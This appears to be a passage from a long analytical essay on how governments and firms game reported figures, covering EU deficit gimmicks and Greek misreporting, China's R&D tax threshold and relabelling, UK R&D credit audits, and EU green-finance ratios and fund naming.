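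| Recession, when cuts hurt more (α = 4) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The second row illustrates Milesi-Ferretti's main proposition: for a given penalty, a rule produces more real adjustment when the budget is more transparent. Transparency also produces more open breaches, unless the penalty for those rises too. The toy model of the three responses never produced both real change and a missed target, because each added point of either placed the same burden on the government as the last. Here the burden grows with each point, so governments use all three responses.

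### What the data show

Koen and van den Noord tested whether governments used gimmicks more when their finances were worse. They removed the effect of known gimmicks to get a "bare" deficit for each country and year, then counted how often governments had used gimmicks at each deficit level. Governments used them in 13 of 37 cases when the bare deficit was below 2% of GDP, and in 13 of 16 when it was above 7%. Countries where the finance minister had firm control of the budget used fewer gimmicks. Britain, for example, used them in 2 years out of 11, compared with 8 for Italy.

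A government with a bare deficit between 3% and 4% has the most to gain from a small gimmick, because a slight reduction brings it under the limit. Only 5 of 16 such cases involved one, which fits poorly with the idea that the limit itself prompted the gimmicks. The sample is small, and the catalogue includes only gimmicks that someone had discovered and could quantify.

Von Hagen and Wolff avoided that problem by using the stock-flow adjustment, which picks up hidden borrowing without anyone having to discover how it was done. They reasoned that if governments weren't using adjustments to hide borrowing, the adjustments should be uncorrelated with the deficit. Across the 15 countries, the correlation was −0.03 until 1997 and −0.53 from 1998 to 2003, when the Pact was in force. In the later period, the countries and years with the lowest reported deficits tended to have the largest adjustments.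 The pattern was strongest for the part of the deficit that comes from recessions, where adjustments offset almost all of the change, as Milesi-Ferretti's model predicts.

Countries like Finland could produce a correlation between low deficits and large adjustments without creative accounting, since a government that runs a surplus and buys assets has both. When von Hagen and Wolff dropped the surplus years, the link disappeared for governments whose debt they expected to grow by less than 3% of GDP, but remained for those above it. That difference is hard to explain without the limit, though the evidence covers only six years under the Pact.

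Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026) question how far research on these adjustments can be trusted. In *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, they show that a sign error in calculating the adjustment puts the deficit back into it, so the adjustments seem to rise sharply in every crisis because deficits do. In their data for 27 countries from 1995 to 2024, the faulty version has a correlation of −0.77 with the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments), and the corrected version −0.13. They also find that the corrected adjustments do not predict later budget balances.

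This criticism barely applies to von Hagen and Wolff. They subtracted the deficit correctly, and they found large adjustments alongside *small* deficits, whereas the error produces large adjustments alongside large ones. The corrected series also has a weakness. It starts from the change in the debt ratio, and GDP growth lowers that ratio even when debt stays the same. If debt is 60% of GDP and GDP grows by 4% in money terms, the ratio drops by 2.3 points in a year with a balanced budget and no adjustment. The average adjustment that Alves and colleagues report is −2.4% of GDP, so growth may explain most of it.

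Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, studied which governments hide borrowing and when. They scored 14 EU countries on budget transparency, for example on whether independent auditors check the annual accounts, and compared stock-flow adjustments between 1990 and 2007. In countries as opaque as Italy and Portugal, the adjustment grew by about 0.5% of GDP with each year closer to an election. The Pact also raised adjustments, but only in countries about as opaque as Greece, where it added about 4% of GDP. Neither effect appeared in the most transparent countries.

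They also traced the hidden money to particular accounts in the six countries with detailed enough data. Most of it came from subsidies booked as share purchases, and some from goods that governments had received but not recorded. In 2002, an election year, Eurostat challenged Portugal over €7.4 billion paid to seven public enterprises, including the Lisbon metro, and the government refused to provide information. Portugal first reported a deficit of 2.2% of GDP for 2001, but the figure later doubled to 4.4%.

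Alt and colleagues treat each country's transparency as fixed, so the score could be a proxy for some other lasting trait, such as a weak civil service. Their result is still consistent with the model and with Koen and van den Noord's finding about finance ministers.

### Greece and the power to inspect

Greece joined the euro after the May 2000 convergence report estimated its 1999 deficit at 1.6% of GDP. An audit by a new government in 2004 and corrections by Eurostat eventually raised this to 5.8%, according to *The Greek data crises*. Eurostat concluded that Greece had misreported its figures since 1997. Eurostat had no way to inspect the underlying accounts, and in 2005 EU governments rejected a proposal to let it do so.

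Five years later it happened again. In April 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year. A new government raised this to 12.5% in October, and by November 2010 the figure had reached 15.4%. Part of the increase was real, because the first number was a forecast made early in a bad year, and the Council of the European Union (2010) noted that the public wage bill alone had overshot its target by 0.7% of GDP. But EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010) quoted a European Commission report that found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009". The misreported items included hospital debts, EU grants and swaps, each worth hundreds of millions of euros according to Neos Kosmos.

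Outsiders still struggled to get the records. In February 2010, Agence Europe (2010) reported that Greece had missed the deadline for explaining the Goldman Sachs swaps and had blamed a strike at the finance ministry. When Eurostat published a Greek deficit of 13.6% in April, an EU official told ForexLive (2010) that the swaps were "not in the numbers yet".

In a regulation of July 2010, EU governments gave Eurostat the power they had earlier refused it. Its staff can visit a country where they see significant risks and inspect the accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds. Twice a year, governments also reconcile their deficits with the change in debt, item by item, and Eurostat treats any mismatch as an error they must correct. Eurostat has also moved some bodies back into the government accounts. When it counted the agencies winding down two failed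 German banks as part of the government, Germany's debt rose from 74.4% of GDP in 2009 to 83.2% in 2010.

A 2011 law also allowed fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, whether on purpose or through serious negligence. The Council fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years, and it fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 because the state of Salzburg had understated its debt. Spain's fine was less than 1% of the legal maximum. In both cases the misreporting came from a regional government that Eurostat's usual contacts in the capital did not control.

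### Whether manipulation fell or moved

Those fines were small, but the Council has never collected one for openly breaking the 3% limit. When Spain and Portugal became liable for such a fine in 2016, it set the amount at zero. In the model, a government that faces closer inspection and no real penalty for a breach stops hiding its deficit and reports it. That is roughly what has happened. Rosu (2026), in *11 Of 27 EU Member Countries Posted Over 3% Of GDP Deficits*, lists Romania at 7.9% for 2025, Belgium at 5.2% and France at 5.1%. The pandemic, energy prices and rearmament would have pushed deficits up anyway, so the change in enforcement cannot explain all of the increase.

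Some of the effort to get around limits has moved to national rules. Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing separately from the EU, and in 2022 the government set up a €100 billion fund for its armed forces outside that limit. In 2025 it added a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Eurostat counts both funds' spending toward Germany's deficit, so they help only with the German rule. The EU's own borrowing is a bigger omission from the EU figures, because the grants it has paid to governments since the pandemic come from debt that appears in no member's total.

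The EU has also started to make exceptions openly. Since 2025, governments have been able to apply for a clause that lets them exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028 for extra defence, and more than a dozen have done so. The clause defines defence by COFOG, a classification that Eurostat can check, rather than by NATO's looser definition, so a government would find it harder to count spending like Italy's coast guard.

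Since 2024 each country has had a ceiling on the growth of its own spending over four to seven years. The Commission calculates the ceiling from a projection of the country's debt. Alves and colleagues point out that these projections set the stock-flow adjustment (the change in debt that the deficit doesn't account for) to zero after the first two years for every country except Finland, Greece and Luxembourg. A government that expects to borrow outside the deficit therefore gets a looser ceiling than its debt justifies.

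Capping spending can also lead governments to hand out money through the tax system. The working paper *On the unintended consequence of fiscal rules* (2026) links such rules to tax expenditures, which are tax breaks used in place of spending. The EU's spending ceiling accounts for this by counting new tax cuts as spending, but that doesn't show whether a tax break leads firms to do anything they would not have done anyway.

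## Research tax breaks: China's threshold and Britain's credits

A government that gives tax breaks for research has to decide which spending counts as research. An accountant can confirm that a company paid an engineer £60,000, but payroll records don't show whether the work was research. That depends on the purpose of the work and on what the engineer didn't yet know. AI safety research is hard to separate from other work for the same reason, which makes these tax breaks the closest older parallel to a safety share.

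These figures come from companies that want money rather than governments protecting a reputation. NATO has 32 members, while China's tax office holds returns from hundreds of thousands of manufacturers, so economists can look for patterns that no comparison of governments could show.

### The five Frascati tests

The standard definition of research and development comes from the Frascati Manual, a handbook for statisticians that the OECD first issued in 1963 and last revised in 2015. Work counts only if it passes five tests, which the table applies to an invented company that makes water pumps.

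| Test | The work must | The pump maker passes if its engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Aim at findings that are new to the industry, not only to the company | Try an alloy that nobody has used in seawater pumps |
| Creative | Start from ideas that are not obvious | Have their own hypothesis about why older alloys corrode |
| Uncertain | Have an outcome, cost or duration that nobody can know in advance | Can't tell whether the alloy will last a month or ten years |
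| Systematic | Follow a plan and keep records | Write down each trial and its result |
| Transferable or reproducible | Produce results that others could use or repeat | Could hand their notes to another team |

Ordinary engineering passes the last two tests, because good engineers plan their work and write it down. The first three are harder to apply because they are matters of degree. Resizing a pump with a textbook formula to fit a customer's narrower pipe isn't research. But suppose the customer wants to pump gritty water, for which the formula is unreliable. The outcome is then slightly uncertain, though the engineer expects to find a size that works after a few attempts, and does.

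To qualify in Britain, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve, according to HMRC (2023), the British tax authority. Work in the arts, humanities and social sciences doesn't qualify. Whether work on the gritty water qualifies depends on how skilled the hypothetical professional is assumed to be, and the company gives the first account of that.

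### China's high-technology scheme

Companies that China's InnoCom programme certifies as high-technology enterprises pay 15% tax on all their profit instead of the normal 25%. Before 2008, a company had to spend at least 5% of its sales on research to qualify. Since then, the threshold has been 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales up to 200 million and 3% for larger ones.

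A hypothetical company has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 20 million, and spends 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales, on research. Its threshold for the tax break is 3%, or 9 million, so it is 1.5 million short. It could spend another 1.5 million on research, which would reduce its profit by that amount, or it could relabel 1.5 million of existing costs, such as managers' salaries, as research.

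| Choice | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 2.5% | 20 million | 5 million | 15 million |
| Spend 1.5 million more on research | 18.5 million | 2.8 million | 15.7 million |
| Relabel 1.5 million | 20 million | 3 million | 17 million |

Relabelling saves 2 million yuan in tax every year. The extra research also pays for itself, even if it leads to no discoveries, and would for any gap of up to about 2.35 million yuan. A company that expects its research to be useful has another reason to do it. The table leaves out the cost of certification and the risk of punishment for relabelling.

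To qualify, companies must also employ enough graduates and research staff, and high-technology products must make up 60% of their sales. They must meet the requirements for three years, apply for certification and pass a special audit.

### Bunching at the thresholds

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011 and official survey data for 2006 and 2007. About 8% of the companies in the tax data reported any research, and the median company among them spent 1.5% of sales on it.

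Each threshold is a notch, so the economists looked for bunching by counting the companies at each level of research spending. In 2011, large companies bunched only at 3%, medium ones only at 4% and small ones only at 6%. Before 2008, the only spike was at 5%. Foreign-owned companies already paid reduced rates then, and the large ones showed no clear bunching. They began to bunch at 3% once the reform removed their special treatment. These patterns are hard to explain without the tax cut.

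Chen and colleagues estimated how many companies would have been at each level without the scheme by fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the stretch around each threshold. Comparing the curve with the actual counts, they found that in 2011 the scheme raised average reported research within that stretch by 25% for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones. Many companies just below a threshold did not move, including half of the large ones that could have. The scheme's other conditions probably kept them out.

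As with the 12 NATO members that only just reached 2%, the bunching does not show whether the extra research was real.

### Where the money came from

Chinese accounting rules count research as part of "administrative expenses", a category that also includes office salaries, business travel and equipment. If companies were moving office costs into research, their other administrative expenses should be unusually low at the threshold.

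For large companies, administrative expenses other than research dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the 3% they needed to qualify for the tax break. The drop was 1.3% of sales for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones. Companies well away from the threshold showed no such pattern, and neither did companies at a threshold meant for a different size group.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether companies understated their sales to raise their research share, and found no evidence that they did. Companies also did not crowd just above 200 million yuan in sales, where the threshold falls from 4% to 3%. One reason is that China's value-added tax produces an invoice for each sale, which gives the tax office a record from the customer's side. Managers may also dislike understating sales because others judge their performance by sales. Suppliers' invoices similarly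 make it hard to invent research costs from nothing. But an invoice is little help in deciding whether a salary or a computer was for research, and the companies relabelled costs of this kind, which no outside record could contradict.

The drop in office costs also has innocent explanations. A company might really have cut its office budget to pay for research. Or it might have been doing more research than it recorded, and begun to count it properly once the count was worth money. Italy's defence minister offered a similar explanation for the coast guard. Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was innocent and found that their main results hardly changed, but they did not test the case in which most of it was. They also caution that the drop alone does not measure the scheme's effect, because companies that choose to join differ from those that don't.

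### The estimate of 24.2%

To estimate the amount of relabelling, Chen and colleagues built a model of the companies' choice. The simulated companies differ in productivity, in the cost of expanding research (high for those with few good ideas to work on) and in the cost of getting certified. Each company decides whether to reach the threshold and, if so, how much of its reported research will be real. The economists simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted five unknown numbers until the results resembled the real data on large companies, which do more than 80% of the research.

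The cost of relabelling depends on δ, the relabelled share of reported research:

*cost of relabelling, per yuan of reported research = (e^(ηδ) − 1) / η*

They estimated η at about 6.8, so the cost of relabelling climbs faster than in the toy model of the three responses. When 10% of reported research is relabelled, relabelling the next yuan costs about twice as much as relabelling the first. At 24% it costs about five times as much, and at 42% about 17 times. The cost represents the chance that the tax office catches the company and the punishment that follows.

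The cost of relabelling depends on its share of the research budget, so doing more real research makes relabelling safer. Padding of 2 million yuan is a fifth of a 10 million budget but only a tenth of a 20 million one. Companies in the model therefore tend to combine real research with relabelling.

On average, 24.2% of the research that certified companies reported was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and was highest among companies with the fewest good research projects. The average is close to the simple ratio of a quarter because it depends heavily on the drop in office costs, which is the main evidence in the data for the value of η.

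The 24.2% is a share of all reported research. Relabelling probably made up a much larger share of the increase that the scheme caused. A large company that reports exactly 3% of sales and relabels the average amount spends about 2.27% of sales on real research. The scheme raised real research by 16.4% at the median company, so this company would have spent about 1.95% without it. Its reported research therefore rose by 1.05 points, of which only 0.32 were real, so about 70% of the increase was relabelling. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

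Earlier versions of the research gave different figures. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in a summary with the same title, attributed 45% of the increase to relabelling by comparing an 18.8% rise in research with an 8.3% fall in administrative expenses. A later summary on the economics site VoxEU used a model and put the share at about 30%. The three figures do not agree. The 2021 paper has the best-developed method, but relabelling can only be estimated at about a quarter of the research companies report, and quite possibly most of what they add. The evidence is not good enough for a more precise estimate.

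The productivity data suggest that some of the response was real. The model implies that doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by 9%, and that the scheme raised productivity by 0.8% on average among the companies near the threshold. Reclassifying salaries as research shouldn't raise productivity. Chen and colleagues also argue that relabelling explains why Chinese research had looked so unproductive in earlier work, because economists had divided the gains by a total that included office costs.

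### Why a threshold can beat a plain credit

Economists usually dislike thresholds because they give companies far below or already above them no reason to do more research. The usual alternative is a tax credit, such as the American one, which pays a percentage of any research above a company's normal level. Chen and colleagues compared the two by the tax a government gives up relative to the real research it gets, so a lower ratio is better. With no relabelling, the ratio is 0.15 for the credit and 2.5 for the Chinese scheme.

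Relabelling changes the result because a company can pad its whole research figure, not only the increase. Say a company normally spends 100 million yuan on research, and a 20% credit on the increase persuades it to spend 110 million. If it reports honestly, the government pays 2 million for 10 million of new research. If 24% of what it reports is relabelled, it reports about 145 million and collects about 9 million for the same new research. In the full simulation, relabelling at this rate raises the credit's score to 4.13, which is worse than the threshold's.

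The two policies do equally well when companies relabel 13.85% of what they report under the credit. Whether a country's companies relabel more or less than that depends on its auditors. Under a credit, every company that does research can gain by padding its claim, so the tax office has to spread its checks over all of them. The Chinese scheme limits that gain to companies that apply for certification, so the tax office can check them closely.

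This result depends on an assumption, because nobody observed Chinese companies under a credit. Chen and colleagues assumed that thinner checks would make relabelling cheaper, and set its cost to give the same 24%. At the cost they estimated for the Chinese scheme, companies would relabel nothing under a credit, since each relabelled yuan would earn so little, and the credit would do better.

A more generous threshold scheme also attracts companies with few good projects. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% therefore raises the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. A higher threshold instead selects for companies with better projects. Raising it from 3% to 6% and lowering the tax rate to 12% would produce twice as much extra real research at a similar cost per unit.

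Chen and colleagues also estimated the scheme's overall effect on welfare. If a company's research benefits only itself, the scheme slightly reduces welfare, almost entirely because companies waste money on certification and on disguising costs. The loss disappears if doubling research across the economy raises every company's productivity by 6.9% through shared knowledge. Other economists have estimated that effect at around 20%, so the scheme may be worthwhile even with a quarter of the research relabelled.

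### Britain's credits and the random audits

Britain ran the kind of policy that Chen and colleagues warned about on the basis of their simulation. Its tax reliefs paid companies for qualifying research from the first pound, with no threshold or advance certification. One scheme was for small and medium-sized companies, and a less generous one was mainly for large companies. Claims rose from 43,665, worth £4.0 billion, in 2015–16 to 89,300, worth £6.6 billion, in 2020–21, when HMRC could examine only a limited number in detail.

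For years HMRC thought it was losing little to error and fraud. Its published estimate for 2020–21 was 3.6% of the relief, or £336 million. A 2022 investigation by *The Times* found advisers encouraging dubious claims, including one for creating a vegan menu in a pub, according to NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*.

HMRC then picked 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies at random and had compliance officers audit each one in full. Officers normally examine claims that look suspicious, which recovers more money but reveals little about the rest. The new estimate was 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, more than four times the old rate. The rate for the small-company scheme was 24.4%.

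That figure is almost the same as the Chinese 24.2% only by coincidence. The British figure covers money that auditors would have refused, including money claimed by honest mistake, while the Chinese one is an estimate of relabelling based on a pattern in company accounts.

About half of the claims had something wrong with them. Officers found no qualifying research in a quarter of the claims, and real research with an inflated claim in another 19%. They found signs of fraud in fewer than 10%. That figure is probably too low, because HMRC calls something fraud only when an officer finds evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. But many of these companies may have sincerely believed that their ordinary work was research, as a plumber might after solving an awkward problem, particularly if an adviser had called.

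The results by industry support that reading. Errors made up 9% of the value of claims from professional, scientific and technical companies and 17% in manufacturing, but 42% in wholesale and retail and 87% in education. They made up 78% of the value of claims for less than £10,000 of spending, against 13% for those above £1 million. In the sample, the error rate was almost the same for companies that used a specialist research-claim agent (25% of value) as for those that did not (24%), although many people blamed these agents and HMRC reported some serious abuse by them.

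### Detailed forms, advance notice and named officers

HMRC brought in several new rules during 2023. They make relabelling harder in different ways:

- Since April 2023, a company claiming for the first time, or after a long gap, has had to notify HMRC within six months of the end of the accounting period. Relabelling is easiest in hindsight, when an adviser can go through old accounts looking for costs that might pass as research. A deadline cuts that short.
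- Since August 2023, every claim has needed an additional information form about the research and its costs. A company that has only a vague idea of its scientific uncertainty has to put it in writing, where an officer can judge it.
- Each claim must name a company officer who supports it, along with any agent involved. This makes it harder for an adviser to file a claim that the directors don't understand.

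The first rule brings the British system closer to the Chinese one, in which companies apply before they benefit. Chen and colleagues thought that advance registration and auditing might have limited Chinese relabelling to a quarter.

HMRC also cut the rate of relief for small companies in April 2023, hired 300 more people to work on errors and set up a unit for abusive claims. The claim counts in the table come from *An examination of 2025's R&D Tax Credit Statistics* by Leyton, a consultancy, which copies official data. The estimates of error and fraud are HMRC's, and those for 2021–22 and 2022–23 come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025).

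| Year | All claims | Claims under the small-company scheme | Error and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 87,180 | 76,135 | 16.7% (£1.13 billion) |
| 2021–22 | 83,220 | 71,805 | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) |
| 2022–23 | 63,780 | 53,150 | 9.9% (£759 million) |
| 2023–24 | 46,950 | 36,885 | 6.4% (£493 million) |

The drop in claims begins in 2022–23 because the form applied to any claim companies submitted after 8 August 2023, including claims for earlier years.

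*R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the number of claims kept falling in 2024–25, to a provisional 40,325. HMRC believes the form is a key reason. Yet the relief claimed rose by 5% to £8.2 billion, and the research spending behind it rose by 7% to £51 billion. Most of the missing claims were small, and the random audits had found the highest error rates among small claims.

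The number of claims fell by 46% between 2020–21 and 2023–24, but the officers had found no research at all in only about a quarter of the claims they examined. So some companies with genuine research probably stopped claiming as well, either because the form was too much work or because the lower rate made a small claim pointless.

It is harder to tell whether those companies also stopped doing the research. *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown* (Ingham, 2026) reported a survey in which six in ten small and medium-sized companies had cut research spending since the crackdown. That could be a real loss, but a company might also report a cut because it stopped counting ordinary engineering as research, even if the same engineers were still doing the same work.

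The latest error figures are weaker evidence of improvement than the table suggests. HMRC's range for 2023–24 is 3.8% to 11.1%, which includes the previous year's 9.9%, and it found no statistically significant change in the rate for the small-company scheme. It also changed its method for large companies that year, replacing assumptions with reviews of randomly sampled claims. The big improvement came earlier, between 2021–22 and 2022–23, but the form, the extra staff and the rate cut were all arriving within a couple of years of one another, and nobody has separated their effects.

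Britain's National Audit Office reported that its head had qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, partly because of error and fraud in the research reliefs. According to the tax publisher Ross Martin, he had raised the same concern every year since 2019–20, the first year for which HMRC produced an estimate of the losses. This outside scrutiny helps because HMRC both runs the reliefs and estimates those losses.

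For 2024–25 and 2025–26 HMRC projects an overall rate of 5.3%, though it calls these figures illustrative. The projected rate for small and medium-sized companies is 11% in both years, about the same as the 11.1% it measured in their old scheme for 2023–24. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), from a consultancy that advises claimants, suggests that the easy cases have gone and the remaining ones depend on technical judgement. This explanation is plausible, although consultancies tend to argue that the rules are strict enough. HMRC can use a form to catch a pub that claims for its menu, but two honest engineers could read the same form and disagree about whether the gritty-water pump was research.

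## Green ratios in finance

Banks, investment funds and corporate borrowers publish figures on how green they are, and investors use them to decide where to put their money. These environmental, social and governance (ESG) figures include the green asset ratio of EU banks, the 80% rule for funds with green names, and the targets in bonds that cost the borrower more if it misses them. Much of the trouble in green finance came from the definitions themselves, whereas in the earlier cases the organizations reporting the figures mostly stretched definitions that others had written. The EU first defined green so narrowly that banks looked less green than they were, and later changed its definitions.

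### The green asset ratio

The EU has a list of economic activities that it regards as environmentally sustainable, known as the taxonomy, with technical criteria for each. An activity that meets all its criteria is "aligned". Banks calculate their share of aligned assets under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021):

*green asset ratio = assets that finance aligned activities / total covered assets*

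Covered assets are mainly loans, bonds, shares and repossessed property. Lending to central governments is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. If a bank knows what a loan pays for, it counts the part that finances an aligned activity in the numerator. For a general loan it uses the borrower's published figures, so €100 million lent to a utility with 40% aligned turnover adds €40 million to the numerator and €100 million to the denominator.

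Until the EU changed the rule, loans to small companies and to companies outside the EU counted in the ratio's denominator but could never count in its numerator. The European Banking Federation, the banks' lobby group, complained in *Green Asset Ratio* (2024) that a bank's ratio fell as it lent more to such borrowers, even if the loans were green. The rule arose because most of these borrowers had no duty to publish taxonomy figures.

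The first reported ratios were very low, averaging slightly below 3% according to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks. The EBA (2025) attributed this partly to the structure of the ratio and found higher levels when it matched the numerator to the denominator. It also noted that few activities could yet demonstrate alignment. An activity must pass every test for harm to other environmental goals, and companies often blame low alignment on the difficulty of proving that they pass, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2025). For example, a clean factory may count as zero because its owner lacks the paperwork on chemicals.

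### Two banks with the same green loans

Northbank and Southbank are invented banks. Each has €100 billion of covered assets, including €10 billion of wind-farm loans that meet every taxonomy criterion. Northbank lent all its wind-farm money to large EU companies that publish taxonomy figures. Southbank lent €2 billion of its wind-farm money to such companies and the other €8 billion to small ones. Northbank's loans to companies with no duty to report total €10 billion, none of it green. Southbank's total €60 billion, including the €8 billion for wind farms.

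| Rule | Northbank | Southbank |
|---|---|---|
| Everything counted on both sides | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Old rule | 10/100 = 10% | 2/100 = 2% |
| New rule, non-reporting companies left out | 10/90 = 11.1% | 2/40 = 5% |
| New rule, Southbank adds its small wind-farm loans | 10/90 = 11.1% | 10/48 = 20.8% |

Under the old rule, Southbank could have reported a green ratio of at most 40%, even if it had financed only wind farms. S&P Global noted that a bank with only sustainable assets could not score above the share of its assets that the rules allowed into the numerator.

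The new rule removes loans to non-reporting companies from the denominator. It lets a bank add some of them back to both the numerator and the denominator if the borrower reports voluntarily or the bank knows what the money is for. Southbank has an obvious reason to add back its loans to wind farms and leave out its loans to garages, because doing so moves it from the bottom of the table to the top without any new lending. But the regulation requires banks to show these optional loans separately, so a careful reader could undo the effect.

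### What happened when the EU changed the rule

The Commission adopted the change in July 2025. It took effect on 28 January 2026, and companies could choose between two sets of rules for their 2025 reports, according to *Omnibus update*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The reform was well justified, because a ratio whose numerator and denominator cover different borrowers reflects a bank's customers more than its greenness. The Commission defended the smaller denominator as more accurate. But banks' reported ratios could now jump while their lending stayed the same. A comparison of 2025 reports by the bank ING, *European Taxonomy disclosures 2025* (2026), found that this had happened. The average gap between banks in the same country had widened from 4% to 9%, mainly because some banks' ratios had jumped when they adopted the new method. PwC's *EU Taxonomy Reporting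 2026* (2026) likewise found that reported alignment had risen while comparability had "rarely been more challenging".

None of these banks broke a rule, so an auditor would have found no violations. Readers needed a year of figures calculated both ways, which they also lacked when Italy began counting its coast guard as defence spending.

The EU had handled an earlier change better. In March 2022 the Commission added some gas and nuclear power to the taxonomy. This widened the numerator, but companies had to report both in separate tables, so anyone who thought gas was not green could subtract it. The 2025 amendment abolished those tables but moved some of their contents into the main ones.

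Other parts of the reform reduced how much banks have to measure. A bank may skip checking its loans with a known purpose if the skipped loans add up to less than 10% of all such loans. This doesn't raise the ratio, since unchecked loans stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator. A bigger concession lets a bank publish no ratio at all until the end of 2027 if it states in its annual report that it claims no sustainable activities under the taxonomy.

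The denominator now also depends on a separate law that decides which companies must publish sustainability reports. In February 2026 the EU narrowed that law to companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and the Commission expects about 10,000 companies to remain covered. When a company drops out, the bank's loans to it leave both the numerator and the denominator unless the bank chooses to include them.

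Banks had also been publishing the ratio in a separate set of disclosures for their supervisors and investors. In August 2025 the EBA temporarily excused them from this. Only three of 30 banks then published the ratio for the second quarter, according to *Thrown under the Omnibus*, a Risk.net article. The suspension was due to end in late 2026, but the EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3172* (2026) dropped the ratio from these disclosures permanently. The ratio and its companion tables had made up 1,346 of the 2,614 data points that large listed banks had to provide. The EBA said it wanted to avoid duplicating what banks report under the taxonomy rules, but a bank that uses the opt-out reports nothing under those rules either.

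Most banks stopped publishing the ratio as soon as they could, which suggests they saw little benefit in a figure that made them look bad. In *EU Taxonomy Disclosures DA substantive review* (2026), the banking lobby group AFME welcomed the better match between numerator and denominator but argued that a ratio of "currently green" activities is still not meaningful.

### Fund names

An investment fund's name works as a promise about what it holds. The share of EU retail funds with ESG terms in their names rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024, and funds that adopted such terms attracted extra money in the following quarters. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidelines on these names, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

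A fund with an ESG term in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its environmental or social aims. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the fund sets out those aims in its own investment strategy. The guidelines' exclusions are stricter. A fund with an environmental word in its name, including "ESG", may not hold companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas, or 50% from high-emission electricity. A fund that calls itself "sustainable" must also put at least half its money into sustainable investments. Funds with words such as "transition" or "social" in their names face only lighter exclusions, for example on tobacco and controversial weapons.

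ESMA (2025) studied how funds reacted to the guidelines, using shareholder notices from the 25 largest fund managers. The notices covered 924 funds that had made changes. About 600 changed their names and 530 changed their written investment policies. A third of the renamed funds did both, so roughly 400 changed only the name and 330 only the policy.

Of the renamed funds, 61% dropped ESG terms altogether and 21% moved to a term with easier conditions. Almost half of those that dropped ESG terms replaced them with words such as "Screened", "Select" or "Committed", which have no conditions attached. ESMA regards this as a possible problem if the new words are meant to suggest the same qualities as the old terms.

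A fund that adopts a new policy does not necessarily change its holdings, because its managers may already have been applying the exclusions without writing them down. ESMA therefore measured how much 4,017 funds held in fossil fuel companies that breached the revenue limits. Renaming alone, without any sale of shares, cut the amount held by funds with environmental or sustainability names from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion.

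Funds that kept their ESG names cut their fossil fuel holdings by about €5 billion, more than 40% from the April 2024 level. Funds that dropped ESG terms from their names cut theirs by only about €500 million. Renaming took more than twice as much fossil fuel money out of the green category as lower holdings did. ESMA cautions that part of the fall in the funds that kept their names came from investors withdrawing money, and that the decline seems to have begun before the final guidelines.

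The funds furthest from compliance were the most likely to drop the name, and each extra percentage point of fossil fuel holdings raised the chance by about two points. This matches the toy model's prediction that, under a flat penalty, reporters with small gaps close them and those with large gaps don't try. Among funds with fossil fuel holdings, those run by American managers were also about 65% more likely to change their names than those run by EU managers. ESMA suggests that hostility to ESG in the United States is one reason.

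ESMA was assessing its own rule, and its conclusions are more positive than its caveats suggest. Outside data from the fund analysts at Morningstar agree on the renaming but are less encouraging about holdings. Morningstar estimated that at least 1,450 funds, about 31% of those the guidelines covered, had changed their names since January 2024. Funds Europe reported that Morningstar also found the policy changes had little effect on portfolios in most cases, although it lacked up-to-date holdings for many funds.

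Even so, renaming a fund differs from the relabelling in the earlier cases. A fund that drops "sustainable" from its name because it owns oil companies is openly missing the target, and its investors are better informed. A fund that replaces the word with "Screened" is harder to defend.

### Bonds with a penalty for missing the target

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but it pays a higher interest rate if it misses a target it set for itself, usually a cut in carbon emissions. The green asset ratio has no such contractual penalty. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, notes that these bonds could work better than ordinary green bonds, but not if companies choose easy targets.

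Companies seem to choose easy targets. The fashion house Chanel promised its bondholders a 10% cut in supply-chain emissions by 2030, but had reportedly already made that cut when it issued the bond. A bond issuer can do this because it sets its own threshold, whereas the tax office set the threshold at which Chinese companies bunched.

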